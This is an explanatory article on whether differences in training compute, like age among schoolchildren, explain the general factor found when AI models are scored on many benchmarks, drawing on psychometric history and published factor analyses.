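# Does training scale explain the general factor in AI benchmark scores?

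## General factors in tests of AI models

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue it, which lets the program answer questions, solve problems and write code. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks contain school arithmetic, and others contain programming exercises or examination questions in law and medicine. When researchers test many models on many benchmarks, the models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, and a single number per model reproduces much of the table of scores.

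In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the same pattern in AI benchmark scores, because AI models differ enormously in how much computation and text went into training them. Anything that raises all scores at once would produce this pattern, as age does among schoolchildren of mixed ages.

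### From a table of scores to a general factor

The table below gives percentage scores for six pretrained models of similar size, each with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The scores come from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model. MMLU-Pro consists of exam-style knowledge questions, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) of varied reasoning puzzles, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval of programming exercises.

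| Model | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 29.6 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 38.5 | 60.2 | 66.2 | 81.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 33.0 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 81.4 |
| Marin 8B | 30.9 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 58.4 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 | 65.2 | 50.5 | 75.7 |

Qwen3.5 ranks first and Apertus 1.0 last in every column, but the order of the models between them varies. Llama 3.1, for example, is second on BBH and fifth on GSM8K. A correlation coefficient measures the agreement between two columns on a scale from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together in a straight line). Correlating every pair of columns gives a second table.

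| | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BBH | 0.93 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1 |

Every entry in the table is positive. Psychologists call this a positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the term to AI benchmarks, requiring every pair to correlate above zero and each correlation to be based on at least five models. The pattern depends on which benchmarks and models are included. Adding HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, breaks it for these six models, because HellaSwag's correlations with the other four benchmarks are 0.05, −0.10, −0.14 and −0.39. The six models all score between 74% and 82% on HellaSwag, so the test barely separates them. In Krakauer's collection, which goes back to much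 weaker models from 2019, HellaSwag correlates positively with every other benchmark.

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that correlates positively with every test in a battery. The quickest way to approximate it is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. This component captures 88% of the variance in the four benchmarks above, compared with 25% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. Six models are far too few to establish anything, but larger collections look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

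A general factor must appear mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever produced them. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay about human intelligence tests, demonstrates this with made-up data. Its simulations drew random positive correlations among five imaginary tests with no common cause, and a single factor still accounted for 47% of the variance on average. With six tests, the figure fell to 43%. A share of 75% on ten benchmarks is therefore well above what arbitrary positive correlations tend to give, so the strength of the AI correlations needs explaining. The factor can't explain that strength, because it is calculated from the correlations alone.

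### The one-factor model

Spearman's model fits on a line:

score = loading × general factor + error

Each benchmark's scores are standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each model has a single value on the general factor, and each benchmark has a single loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The error term is the rest of the score, which includes both skill specific to that benchmark and random noise.

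If the errors on different benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between any two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings. A least-squares fit to the six models gives loadings of about 0.93 for MMLU-Pro, 0.98 for BBH, 0.89 for GSM8K and 0.87 for HumanEval. MMLU-Pro and HumanEval should then correlate at 0.93 × 0.87, or 0.81, and the observed figure is 0.77. The same assumption implies that no correlation should remain between two benchmarks after adjusting for the factor. Human test scores failed that check as data sets grew, and psychologists responded by adding narrower factors beside or beneath the general one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the extended version for AI benchmarks, in which each benchmark has a loading on each of several factors.

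The first component in principal component analysis captures as much of the table's total variance as possible, including variance specific to single benchmarks. Factor analysis separates out each benchmark's own variance and accounts only for what the benchmarks share. Kearns shows algebraically that principal component analysis amounts to the factor model with every error fixed at zero. The choice hardly matters in the six-model table, where the component captures 88% of the variance and the factor 85%. Benchmarks can be noisy, though, and the choice matters more when they are.

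Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their model rankings with those of an older evaluation project, HELM. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which require a free-form answer to match a label exactly, the correlation dropped to 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. These figures are rough because only three models appear in both data sets. Factor analysis has an error term to absorb this kind of disturbance, but principal component analysis does not, so the disturbance ends up in the components. Several of the best-known AI studies use principal components but still refer to a general factor, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with those from factor analysis.

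### Kinds of compute

"Scale" can refer to several quantities. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is a count of operations per parameter per token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations in the tables of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

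Parameter count is a poor substitute for C, so adjusting for parameter count is not the same as adjusting for training. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the same tables. Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times as large, took only slightly more, at 8.4 × 10²³. Their scores are close as well. Llama 3 8B scored 66% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 38% on HumanEval, while Llama 2 70B scored 70% and 30%. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters.

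6ND also omits the computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which many developers run after pretraining. In this stage, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. For Apertus 1.5 8B, this stage comprised 480 updates and about a million attempts. Ruan and colleagues counted only pretraining tokens even for models with further training, reasoning that the additional data was typically a small fraction of the total. That approximation becomes riskier as reinforcement-learning runs grow.

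A model can also use more compute while answering, by writing out its reasoning first, without any change to its parameters. In one experiment in *Apertus 1.5*, a version that had learned from worked reasoning and could reason before answering scored 7 to 18 points higher in mathematics than a version without that training or ability. It scored 12 to 14 points lower on two tests of following instructions, mostly because about a quarter of its reasoning got stuck in repetition and never finished. With reasoning switched off, the two versions had about the same average on text benchmarks. So using more compute while answering can raise some benchmark scores and lower others, and the same parameters can produce two quite different sets of scores.

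Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds a roughly similar number of points. Across the seven sizes of Qwen1.5, a Chinese model series, compute grows 180-fold and the MMLU score rises from 39% to 77%, about five points per doubling. On any single benchmark, however, the curve is S-shaped, flat near the level of guessing and again near the top. The Pythia models are at the lower end of this curve on MMLU. Their compute grows about 170-fold from smallest to largest, but their scores stay at 24 to 27%, about what guessing among four options would earn. Over the same range, their HellaSwag scores rise from 27% to 70%.

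### Families, fine-tunes and checkpoints

Qwen1.5 and Pythia are model families, which are sets of models that one developer built to a similar recipe at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, the first principal component of the benchmark scores rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The compute needed to reach a given score varies widely between families. Training Falcon 180B took eleven times as much compute as training Qwen1.5 14B, but their MMLU scores are within half a point of each other.

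A fine-tune is a model made by training a pretrained model, called the base model, further, usually on far less data, to turn it into a chat assistant or improve it at a particular job. Ruan and colleagues' list of assistants includes five fine-tunes of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from four groups. All five have the same parameter count and the same estimated compute. Their MMLU scores run only from 54% to 57%, while their HumanEval scores run from 18% to 39%. Fine-tuning evidently changed programming ability a good deal but had little effect on general knowledge.

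Checkpoints are saved copies of one model at successive points in its training. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 80.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, at the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. It scored 85.8% after that stage and 89.6% after a further round of training towards preferred answers. A researcher could enter these three checkpoints as separate rows of data.

Most large collections of scores come from leaderboards, which are public tables of results for many models that an operator has run through the same tests under the same conditions. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, listed 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025. Kearns counts 64 distinct architectures among them.

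### Two open questions

Benchmark scores could correlate across models because every benchmark draws on a single ability, or because the models differ in scale. Krakauer suggests other causes that have no close parallel in human testing. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better at everything than early ones. They train on overlapping collections of internet text. They also know the benchmarks and work to raise their scores on them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* divides the possibilities into a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers work to improve each of them because customers want them all. According to the essay, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds to a first approximation.

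The other question is which models to include when computing the correlations. In the table of six models, removing Qwen3.5 lowers the average correlation from 0.85 to 0.66, and the one between MMLU-Pro and GSM8K from 0.85 to 0.39. Two of the remaining five models are closely related, since Apertus 1.5 is Apertus 1.0 trained on about four trillion more tokens. Psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population of people. Kearns doubts that language models form such a population, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes much faster than human abilities do.

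Much of the practical value of a general score depends on why benchmark scores correlate. If one ability underlies the correlations, a model with a high general score should also do well on tasks its developers never prepared it for. If the correlations come from developers working on everything at once, the score predicts performance well for the kinds of task they worked on but may not do so for other tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that is absent from their training data, but notes that outsiders do not know what that data contains.

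The answers also bear on whether "general intelligence" names a property of a single system. A general factor is derived from correlations across several models, so it describes how they differ from one another. The 2007 essay illustrates this with ten attributes of different car models. The leading factor rises with price, weight, engine size and nearly everything else, and falls with fuel economy. It summarises whether a car is bigger or smaller than average, and is not a part inside the car. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a capacity inside the individual that causes the regularity. Benchmark tables establish psychometric *g* for the models in them, but a claim that any one of those models has psychological *g* needs further evidence.

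## How a shared cause such as age or scale produces correlations

Older children know more words than younger ones and are better at arithmetic. A researcher who tests a whole primary school will therefore find that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate, even if the children with large vocabularies are no better at arithmetic than others of their own age. Age here is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them correlate without either affecting the other. The scale of training could make AI benchmark scores correlate in the same way. Psychologists have argued about how to allow for age since the earliest work on the general factor, and much of what they worked out also applies to scale.

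### How much correlation a shared cause adds

Covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. For two test scores X and Y and a third variable Z, such as age, the law of total covariance states that

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | Z)] + Cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z])

where E means an average and the vertical bar means "at a given value of". The first term is the average covariance among children of the same age. The second is the covariance between the average vocabulary score at each age and the average arithmetic score at that age. It depends only on how the averages grow, so it can be large even when the first term is zero.

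Suppose a school's pupils are evenly spread in age from 6 to 12, and the average score on each test rises every year by half the standard deviation among children of the same age. The variance of age is then 3, so age adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.75, to the covariance between any two tests. If scores on two tests are uncorrelated at any given age, they still correlate at 0.43 across the school. If they correlate at 0.5 at each age, they correlate at 0.71 across the school, and age accounts for 60% of the covariance. Within a single year group, the variance of age is only about 0.08, so scores that are uncorrelated at any given age correlate at 0.02.

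A researcher who cannot test one year group at a time can adjust for age instead. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between X and Y after a straight-line adjustment of both for Z:

r(XY·Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ) × r(YZ)) / √[(1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)]

The numerator subtracts the correlation that Z alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result because removing Z also removes some of each score's variance.

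### Age in the study of human intelligence

Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, complained that earlier researchers had invited errors by deliberately mixing people of all ages. His own study compared people's intelligence, as judged by teachers and acquaintances or by school examinations, with how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. He used the partial correlation formula to remove the influence of age, and the results differed a great deal between his samples.

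Among 24 village children, the correlation between discrimination and intelligence was 0.54 after correction for measurement error, and adjusting for age lowered it only to 0.52. In another group of village children, the correlation was −0.39 before the adjustment and +0.41 after it. Teachers had rated the younger children in that group as brighter, while the older ones had better hearing, so age pushed the two measures in opposite directions. Spearman drew no conclusion about intelligence from this group, which was so small that chance alone would produce a correlation like the unadjusted one about one time in three. He used it to show how completely an outside factor can reverse a result.

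At a boys' preparatory school, adjusting for age raised the correlation between pitch discrimination and school order from 0.45 to 0.69. Older boys there stood higher in the school order (a correlation of 0.76) but were no better at telling pitches apart (−0.07). Age therefore added variation to the school order that was unrelated to pitch discrimination, which lowered the unadjusted correlation. Adjusting for a third variable can lower a correlation, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how that variable relates to each of the other two.

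For the preparatory school, Spearman also used a simpler method, subtracting each boy's rank in age from his rank in school. A boy who came 20th in the examinations and 22nd in age was placed just above one who came 15th and 16th, because he had beaten his expected place by two ranks instead of one. Spearman took the original order to measure "Present Efficiency" in subjects such as Latin and mathematics, and the corrected order to measure "Native Capacity". He considered age irrelevant because he had decided beforehand to study inborn ability, but the original order would be more useful to someone choosing a boy to translate a Latin letter.

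Modern intelligence tests include a similar correction. The publisher tests many children at each age, and a child's IQ score is relative to others of that age, so a typical six-year-old and a typical twelve-year-old both score 100. *Weak correlations between cerebellar tests* reports a study of skills that depend on the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in timing and movement. Among the children in the study, every performance measure correlated moderately with age except IQ, which the norms had already adjusted for age.

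In *Crossroads in the Mind of Man*, Kelley (1928) argued that the general factor might come largely from mixed samples. He imagined ten children with two traits that had zero correlation when measured at the same stage of development. He then supposed that the children were tested at different stages, and raised or lowered their scores on both traits by up to two points to match. Child A, who would have scored 8 and 9 at the common stage, was tested early and scored 7 and 8. The adjusted scores correlate at 0.44. Controlling for maturity with the partial correlation formula reduces this to 0.10. The remainder arises because maturity happens to be slightly related to the original traits in so small a group.

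Kelley pointed out that any difference between groups that affects both traits in the same direction has the same effect, and he listed sex, race and upbringing alongside maturity. He accused Spearman of neglecting the problem, since Spearman's groups were usually of mixed ages and, Kelley said, Spearman had not used partial correlation to adjust for age. Spearman did make that adjustment in his 1904 paper, so the charge doesn't fit that work. It fits his later attitude better, because in a 1927 book that Kelley quotes, Spearman mentioned the idea that *g* in children measures only their maturity and thought it hardly worth examining at length.

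Kelley found a general factor in his own data too, but he had not allowed for sex, race or upbringing, and probably not enough for maturity. He was unsure whether any general factor would remain after properly allowing for all four. He also cited the US Army's Alpha tests, whose subjects were all adult men and whose scores a single general factor did not account for. Spearman had objected that those men were too varied a group. Kelley replied that variety ought to create a general factor, so it could not explain the lack of one.

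The same problem arose in research on ageing. Studies of adults of widely varying ages had found that many abilities shared much of their age-related variance, which suggested a common process of decline. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, showed by algebra and simulation that average differences between ages can produce high associations on their own. Two abilities that both decline with age will correlate in a sample of mixed ages even if the people who decline fastest in one are not those who decline fastest in the other. Hofer and his colleagues proposed studying a series of narrow age groups instead, as Hofer and Sliwinski had in *Understanding ageing* (2001).

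In *Correct identification and explanation of age-related changes are always possible*, Molenaar disputed Hofer and Sliwinski's pessimistic view of mixed-age samples and argued that their definition of age was ambiguous. He recovered the true sources of age-related variation from simulated data on people of mixed ages. However, researchers know what kind of process produced the data in a simulation, while the process is usually in dispute when the data come from real people.

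### Correlations among people of the same age

Adjusting for age usually weakens the positive manifold but does not eliminate it. Kelley noted that mental tests still correlated positively within a single age or school grade, though fairly weakly within a grade. More recently, *Reliability, Validity, and Responsiveness of the Chinese Learning Accomplishment Profile (C-LAP)* examined a test of child development covering areas such as language, cognition and fine movement. Adjusting for age lowered the correlations between areas from a range of 0.85 to 0.97 to a range of 0.18 to 0.78. Most of the areas had seemed almost interchangeable only because they all develop quickly in childhood. After the adjustment, language and cognition still correlated at 0.63 in Shanghai and 0.72 in other provinces.

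Some sets of tests show no clear correlation once age is accounted for. The cerebellar study measured how reliably and precisely children learned to blink at a signal, how they adapted to prism glasses, how steadily they tapped a rhythm and how fast they reacted. After a linear adjustment for age, the correlations between these measures were small or absent, and every confidence interval included zero. These are narrow skills, so the result is weak evidence about vocabulary and arithmetic. But it is a real example of tests that all improve with age and have little else in common.

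Among adults, a strong general factor can appear even when age hardly varies. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* reports a general factor that accounted for 64% of the variance in people's levels of ability, or 52% after adjusting for other background variables. Kelley's suspicion that the general factor might vanish in a uniform group therefore looks wrong for human abilities, or at least much too strong. His point about the size of the factor still holds, since correlations of 0.9 among children of mixed ages can fall to 0.2 among children of the same age.

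### Five tests that share only compute

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. If five benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of training compute, and the rest of each score is independent of everything else, then any two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The first principal component captures (1 + 4 × 0.49) / 5 of the variance, which is 59%. After adjusting for compute, the numerator of each partial correlation is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7, so every partial correlation is zero.

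The results for these invented benchmarks resemble those for human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that human cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of their variance. In the invented data, the general factor accounts for 49% of the variance and the first component for 59%. The gap is similar in real data. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of British adults, the first component accounted for 55% of the variance in the cognitive tests and the general factor for 40%, both before adjustment for age and sex.

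The correlations also depend on which models the researcher includes. If the models differ 100-fold in compute instead of 10,000-fold, the spread of log compute is halved, and compute contributes only a quarter as much variance to each score. The independent variance stays the same, so the correlations are weaker, even though the benchmarks and the effect of compute on them have not changed.

| Spread of log compute | Correlation of each test with log compute | Correlation between tests | Share of variance in first component |
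| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 20% |
| Half | 0.44 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.49 | 59% |
| Double | 0.89 | 0.79 | 83% |

Correlations weaken when a sample covers a narrower range, an effect psychologists call range restriction. It can weaken a general factor whether that factor comes from a real ability or from compute, if the sample varies little in that source. In Kelley's example, brothers and sisters have all inherited the same musical gift. A test given only to them would show none of them to be better than the rest, although all of them might far surpass other people. A weak general factor among models with similar compute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much those models differ in other ways.

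If a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance, as in the collection of 156 models and ten benchmarks, its typical loading, or correlation with a benchmark, is about 0.87. Compute could produce the whole factor if it correlated that strongly with every benchmark. If it correlated at 0.7 with each, it would account for correlations of 0.49 between benchmarks, and something else would have to account for the remaining correlation.

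Adjusting for compute works only as well as compute is measured. Suppose that published estimates correlate at 0.9 with the true logarithm of compute and that their errors are unrelated to the scores. In the five-test example, adjusting for these estimates leaves a partial correlation of 0.15 between benchmarks that share nothing but compute. Adjusting instead for parameter count, if it correlates at only 0.7 with true log compute, leaves 0.33. The formula also assumes linear relationships, but benchmark scores follow S-shaped curves, so some shared curvature can remain after the adjustment. A correlation that remains after adjusting for a rough measure of scale is therefore not necessarily evidence of a general ability.

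### Three ways scale could act

The five-test example assumed that compute raises each skill separately. Larger models might answer more factual questions because they have room to store more facts, and write better programs because they were trained on more code, without a shared ability causing both improvements. Compute might instead raise a single ability that all the tests depend on. Or models might differ in a general ability for reasons unrelated to scale, such as a better design, while scale also raises the scores directly. Causal diagrams represent these possibilities with arrows from causes to effects.

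| Arrangement | Arrows | What adjusting for scale leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate effects | Scale → each skill → its own test | No correlation |
| Scale-driven ability | Scale → general ability → every test | The part of the ability that scale does not explain |
| Independent ability | General ability → every test; scale → every test | The whole of the ability |

If scale affects each benchmark score separately, the general factor reflects only scale, and adjusting for scale correctly removes it. If a general ability independent of scale also affects the scores, the unadjusted factor mixes that ability with scale, and adjusting for scale removes the resulting bias. Scale is a confounder in both cases, so treating the unadjusted factor as a measure of general ability would be misleading.

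If scale drives general ability, that ability is a mediator, meaning that compute raises scores by making models more able. The higher scores correctly reflect this greater ability. If log compute correlates at 0.78 with the ability, it accounts for about 60% of the variance in ability between models, and adjusting for compute removes that 60%. The remainder measures how able each model is relative to its compute, which helps in judging a developer's methods but is a poor guide to which model to use. Age-normed tests adjust for age in the same way. A twelve-year-old with an IQ of 100 can solve problems that a six-year-old with an IQ of 100 cannot, but the scores are designed to leave out this difference.

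Correlations may not show whether scale affects test scores through a general ability or directly. Suppose that scale affects scores only through an ability that correlates at 0.78 with log compute and at 0.9 with each of five tests. Each test then correlates at 0.70 with log compute and at 0.81 with every other test, and the partial correlations between tests, controlling for log compute, are 0.63. Now suppose instead that the ability is independent of compute, and that each test depends on log compute with a weight of 0.70 and on the ability with a weight of 0.57. The correlations are the same. A researcher who saw only the scores and the compute figures could not tell whether adjusting for compute had removed a bias or most of the variation in the ability.

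Research on ageing contains a general version of this result. Lindenberger, von Oertzen and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Sectional Age Variance Extraction*, examined a common way of testing whether age affects one ability, such as reasoning, through another, such as mental speed. Lindenberger and Pötter had already shown that every model with such an indirect effect is mathematically equivalent to one in which age affects the two abilities independently.

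The 2011 paper added a case with realistic values for adults tested over a range of 20 years, in which people's decline in one ability was unrelated to their decline in the other. The standard analysis of a single round of testing still attributed between 77% and 100% of the age-related variance in the second ability to the first, depending on how steeply the first declined on average. In that example, a result of 100% was compatible with any correlation between the two declines, from −1 to 1. A leaderboard is also a single round of testing on many individuals, so finding that a general factor statistically accounts for the effect of compute on programming scores would not establish that compute works through a general ability.

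### A test of proportional effects

Tests that depend on the general ability to different degrees provide more information. If scale acts only through one ability, the one-factor model, in which each score is the test's loading times the ability plus an error, gains a second equation:

ability = effect of scale × log compute + everything else

If compute affects scores only through the general factor, its effect on each test must be proportional to that test's loading. Suppose that three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If ten times as much compute raises the first score by 0.4 standard deviations, it must raise the second by 0.3 and the third by 0.2. If compute affects each test separately, the gains need not follow this pattern, and the third test could gain the most. Gains of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 would show that compute affects at least some of the tests other than through the general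 factor.

The test is circular unless the loadings come from comparisons between models of equal scale or from scores adjusted for scale. In the five-test example with separate effects, a factor analysis of the unadjusted scores gives every benchmark a loading of 0.7, its correlation with compute. The effects of compute are then perfectly proportional to the loadings, even though there is no general ability. If adjusting for compute leaves no correlations, there are no loadings to compare, and the test cannot distinguish separate effects from a general ability that compute determines completely.

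A clear failure rules out the model as the two equations state it. *g, a Statistical Myth* says that tests of factor models in general are often decisive when the model fails and uninformative when it passes. But the equations assume linear relationships, and a failure may come from that assumption. Within the Pythia family, more compute raised HellaSwag scores a great deal but left MMLU scores near the level of guessing. These effects were far from proportional, but a floor on MMLU scores could produce that result even if compute worked through a single ability. A fair comparison would use a range of compute in which every benchmark can still distinguish between the models.

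Passing the test is even weaker evidence. If the loadings are nearly equal, scores will pass as long as compute raises them all by about the same amount, which separate effects on each benchmark could easily do. In the earlier table of six models, the four benchmarks had loadings of 0.87 to 0.98. Even a much larger collection of models with loadings like those would hardly distinguish separate effects from a single effect on the general factor. The test needs some benchmarks that depend heavily on the general factor and others that depend on it only slightly.

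Even when tests have very different loadings, something other than a single ability can explain their correlations. In 1914, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when each test draws on a random selection from a large pool of independent abilities, as the 2007 essay recounts. Tests correlate in his model because their selections overlap. For example, a vocabulary test might draw on 320 of 500 equally important abilities, and an arithmetic test on 180. On average, the two tests would share about 115 abilities and so correlate at 0.48. A factor analysis of many such tests would give the vocabulary test a loading of about 0.8 and the arithmetic test a loading of about 0.6.

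If scale raises each of the 500 abilities by the same small amount, through 500 separate effects, the vocabulary score rises by 320 times that amount and the arithmetic score by 180 times. The standard deviations of the two scores are in the ratio √320 to √180, because the variances of independent abilities add up. Measured in standard deviations, the gains are therefore in the ratio 4 to 3, the same as the loadings. The gains pass the proportionality test exactly, even though the models have no single ability for scale to act on.

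Passing the test also doesn't show what causes the ability to change. Models trained with more compute are often newer and may have better training text. If better text raises a general ability, and models with better text also tend to use more compute, scores will still rise with compute in proportion to the loadings. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to change compute while keeping the text and the method fixed.

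### How compute differs from age

The algebra of covariance and partial correlation is the same whether the shared cause is age or compute. Both raise a wide range of scores, and the size of the resulting correlations depends on how wide a range of ages or compute the researcher samples. Both are also correlated with other causes of the scores. Older children have had more schooling, for example, so adjusting for age also removes part of the effect of schooling.

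Unlike a child's age, which does not depend on ability, training compute can depend on how good developers expect a model to be, because they choose how much to use. A company might try several designs at small scale and then spend its large budget on the best one. Compute would then partly reflect quality as well as improve it, and adjusting for compute would remove some of the better design's advantage.

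AI researchers can also run an experiment that psychologists usually can't, because they control compute. Lindenberger and colleagues note that the mechanisms of human development are generally outside experimental control, so psychologists have to rely on statistical adjustment. A developer can train the same design on the same kind of text with ten times the compute and measure how much each score rises. Such experiments are expensive at the largest scales, but with them researchers don't have to guess the effect of compute from a leaderboard.

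Scale also varies far more than age. A twelve-year-old is twice as old as a six-year-old, but within the Qwen1.5 series alone, the largest model used 180 times as much compute as the smallest. A collection of models that spans several orders of magnitude is closer to a sample running from infants to adults than to a school class, so we should expect strong correlations in it under any of the three arrangements. The wide range also makes the choice of units important. Age in years works well enough for most purposes, but adjusting for raw compute instead of its logarithm would let a few enormous models dominate the adjustment and leave much of the effect of scale in the data.

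AI researchers have no agreed compute norms equivalent to the age norms used in intelligence testing. A ten-year-old's score can be compared with the scores of a large sample of other ten-year-olds, and the norms stay usable for years. To build norms for AI models, researchers would first have to decide whether to count only pretraining compute or also the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering. The norms would also go out of date quickly as training methods improved. And because model families need such different amounts of compute to reach the same score, whether a model is above average for its compute depends on which other models the norm includes.

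## Factor analyses that leave scale uncontrolled

Most published factor analyses of AI benchmarks do not adjust scores for scale. Researchers correlate the scores across models of very different sizes, extract one or more factors, and at most check afterwards whether a factor correlates with parameter count. These analyses show how strongly benchmarks correlate, but provide much weaker evidence about why.

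### The studies of 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed HELM scores for 29 models on 27 tasks, which ranged from summarising news articles to solving arithmetic problems. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. The researchers settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the largest for 33%.

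The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above the mean on it and account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. No other model scored much more than 1 standard deviation above the mean. GPT-3 davinci, which has the same 175 billion parameters and the same listed amount of training text as the InstructGPT models, scored almost exactly at the mean. OpenAI had trained the InstructGPT models further to follow instructions, so the factor may largely reflect that training.

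Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. Burnell and colleagues concluded that size matters more for comprehension than for the other two. But with only 29 models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, from 0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension and from 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single factor in a much larger sample, all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, and the factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Both figures were almost the same for 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten language-understanding tasks. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the general factor correlated at 0.48 with model size.

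Most of the leaderboard tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU. Ilić started with 60 tests, including the 57 subject tests that make up MMLU, and dropped those on which too many models scored near the level of guessing. By the paper's count, 22 tests remained, and 19 of them were MMLU subjects such as marketing and world religions. To check that the factor was stable, Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests and compared the factor scores from each. The average correlation was 0.99, but nearly all the tests in both sets came from MMLU, so this mainly shows that different parts of MMLU rank the models similarly. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had the lowest loading, at 0.57.

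Ilić and Gignac removed language models that were too similar from a leaderboard of 3,862, leaving 591. They assembled 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU questions, and left out some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. Based on research on human intelligence, they expected a general factor above four broad abilities: reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a one-factor model fitted poorly. The model they accepted has a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links within three pairs of similar tests. They developed it by exploring the same data they fitted it to, so it needs to be confirmed on other language models.

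The average correlation in this sample was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. It correlated at 0.54 with parameter count across 577 models, or at 0.62 using ranks. Factor scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off, and then rose slowly from 30 billion to 80 billion. According to the published discussion, parameter count accounted for about 25% of the variance in factor scores, but squaring 0.54 gives 29%, and the paper's curved fit adds another 6 percentage points.

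### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of their tests covered spatial abilities. They also ask whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned to do. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that a test of intelligence needs novel problems, and that language models therefore show better evidence of achievement or expertise than of intelligence.

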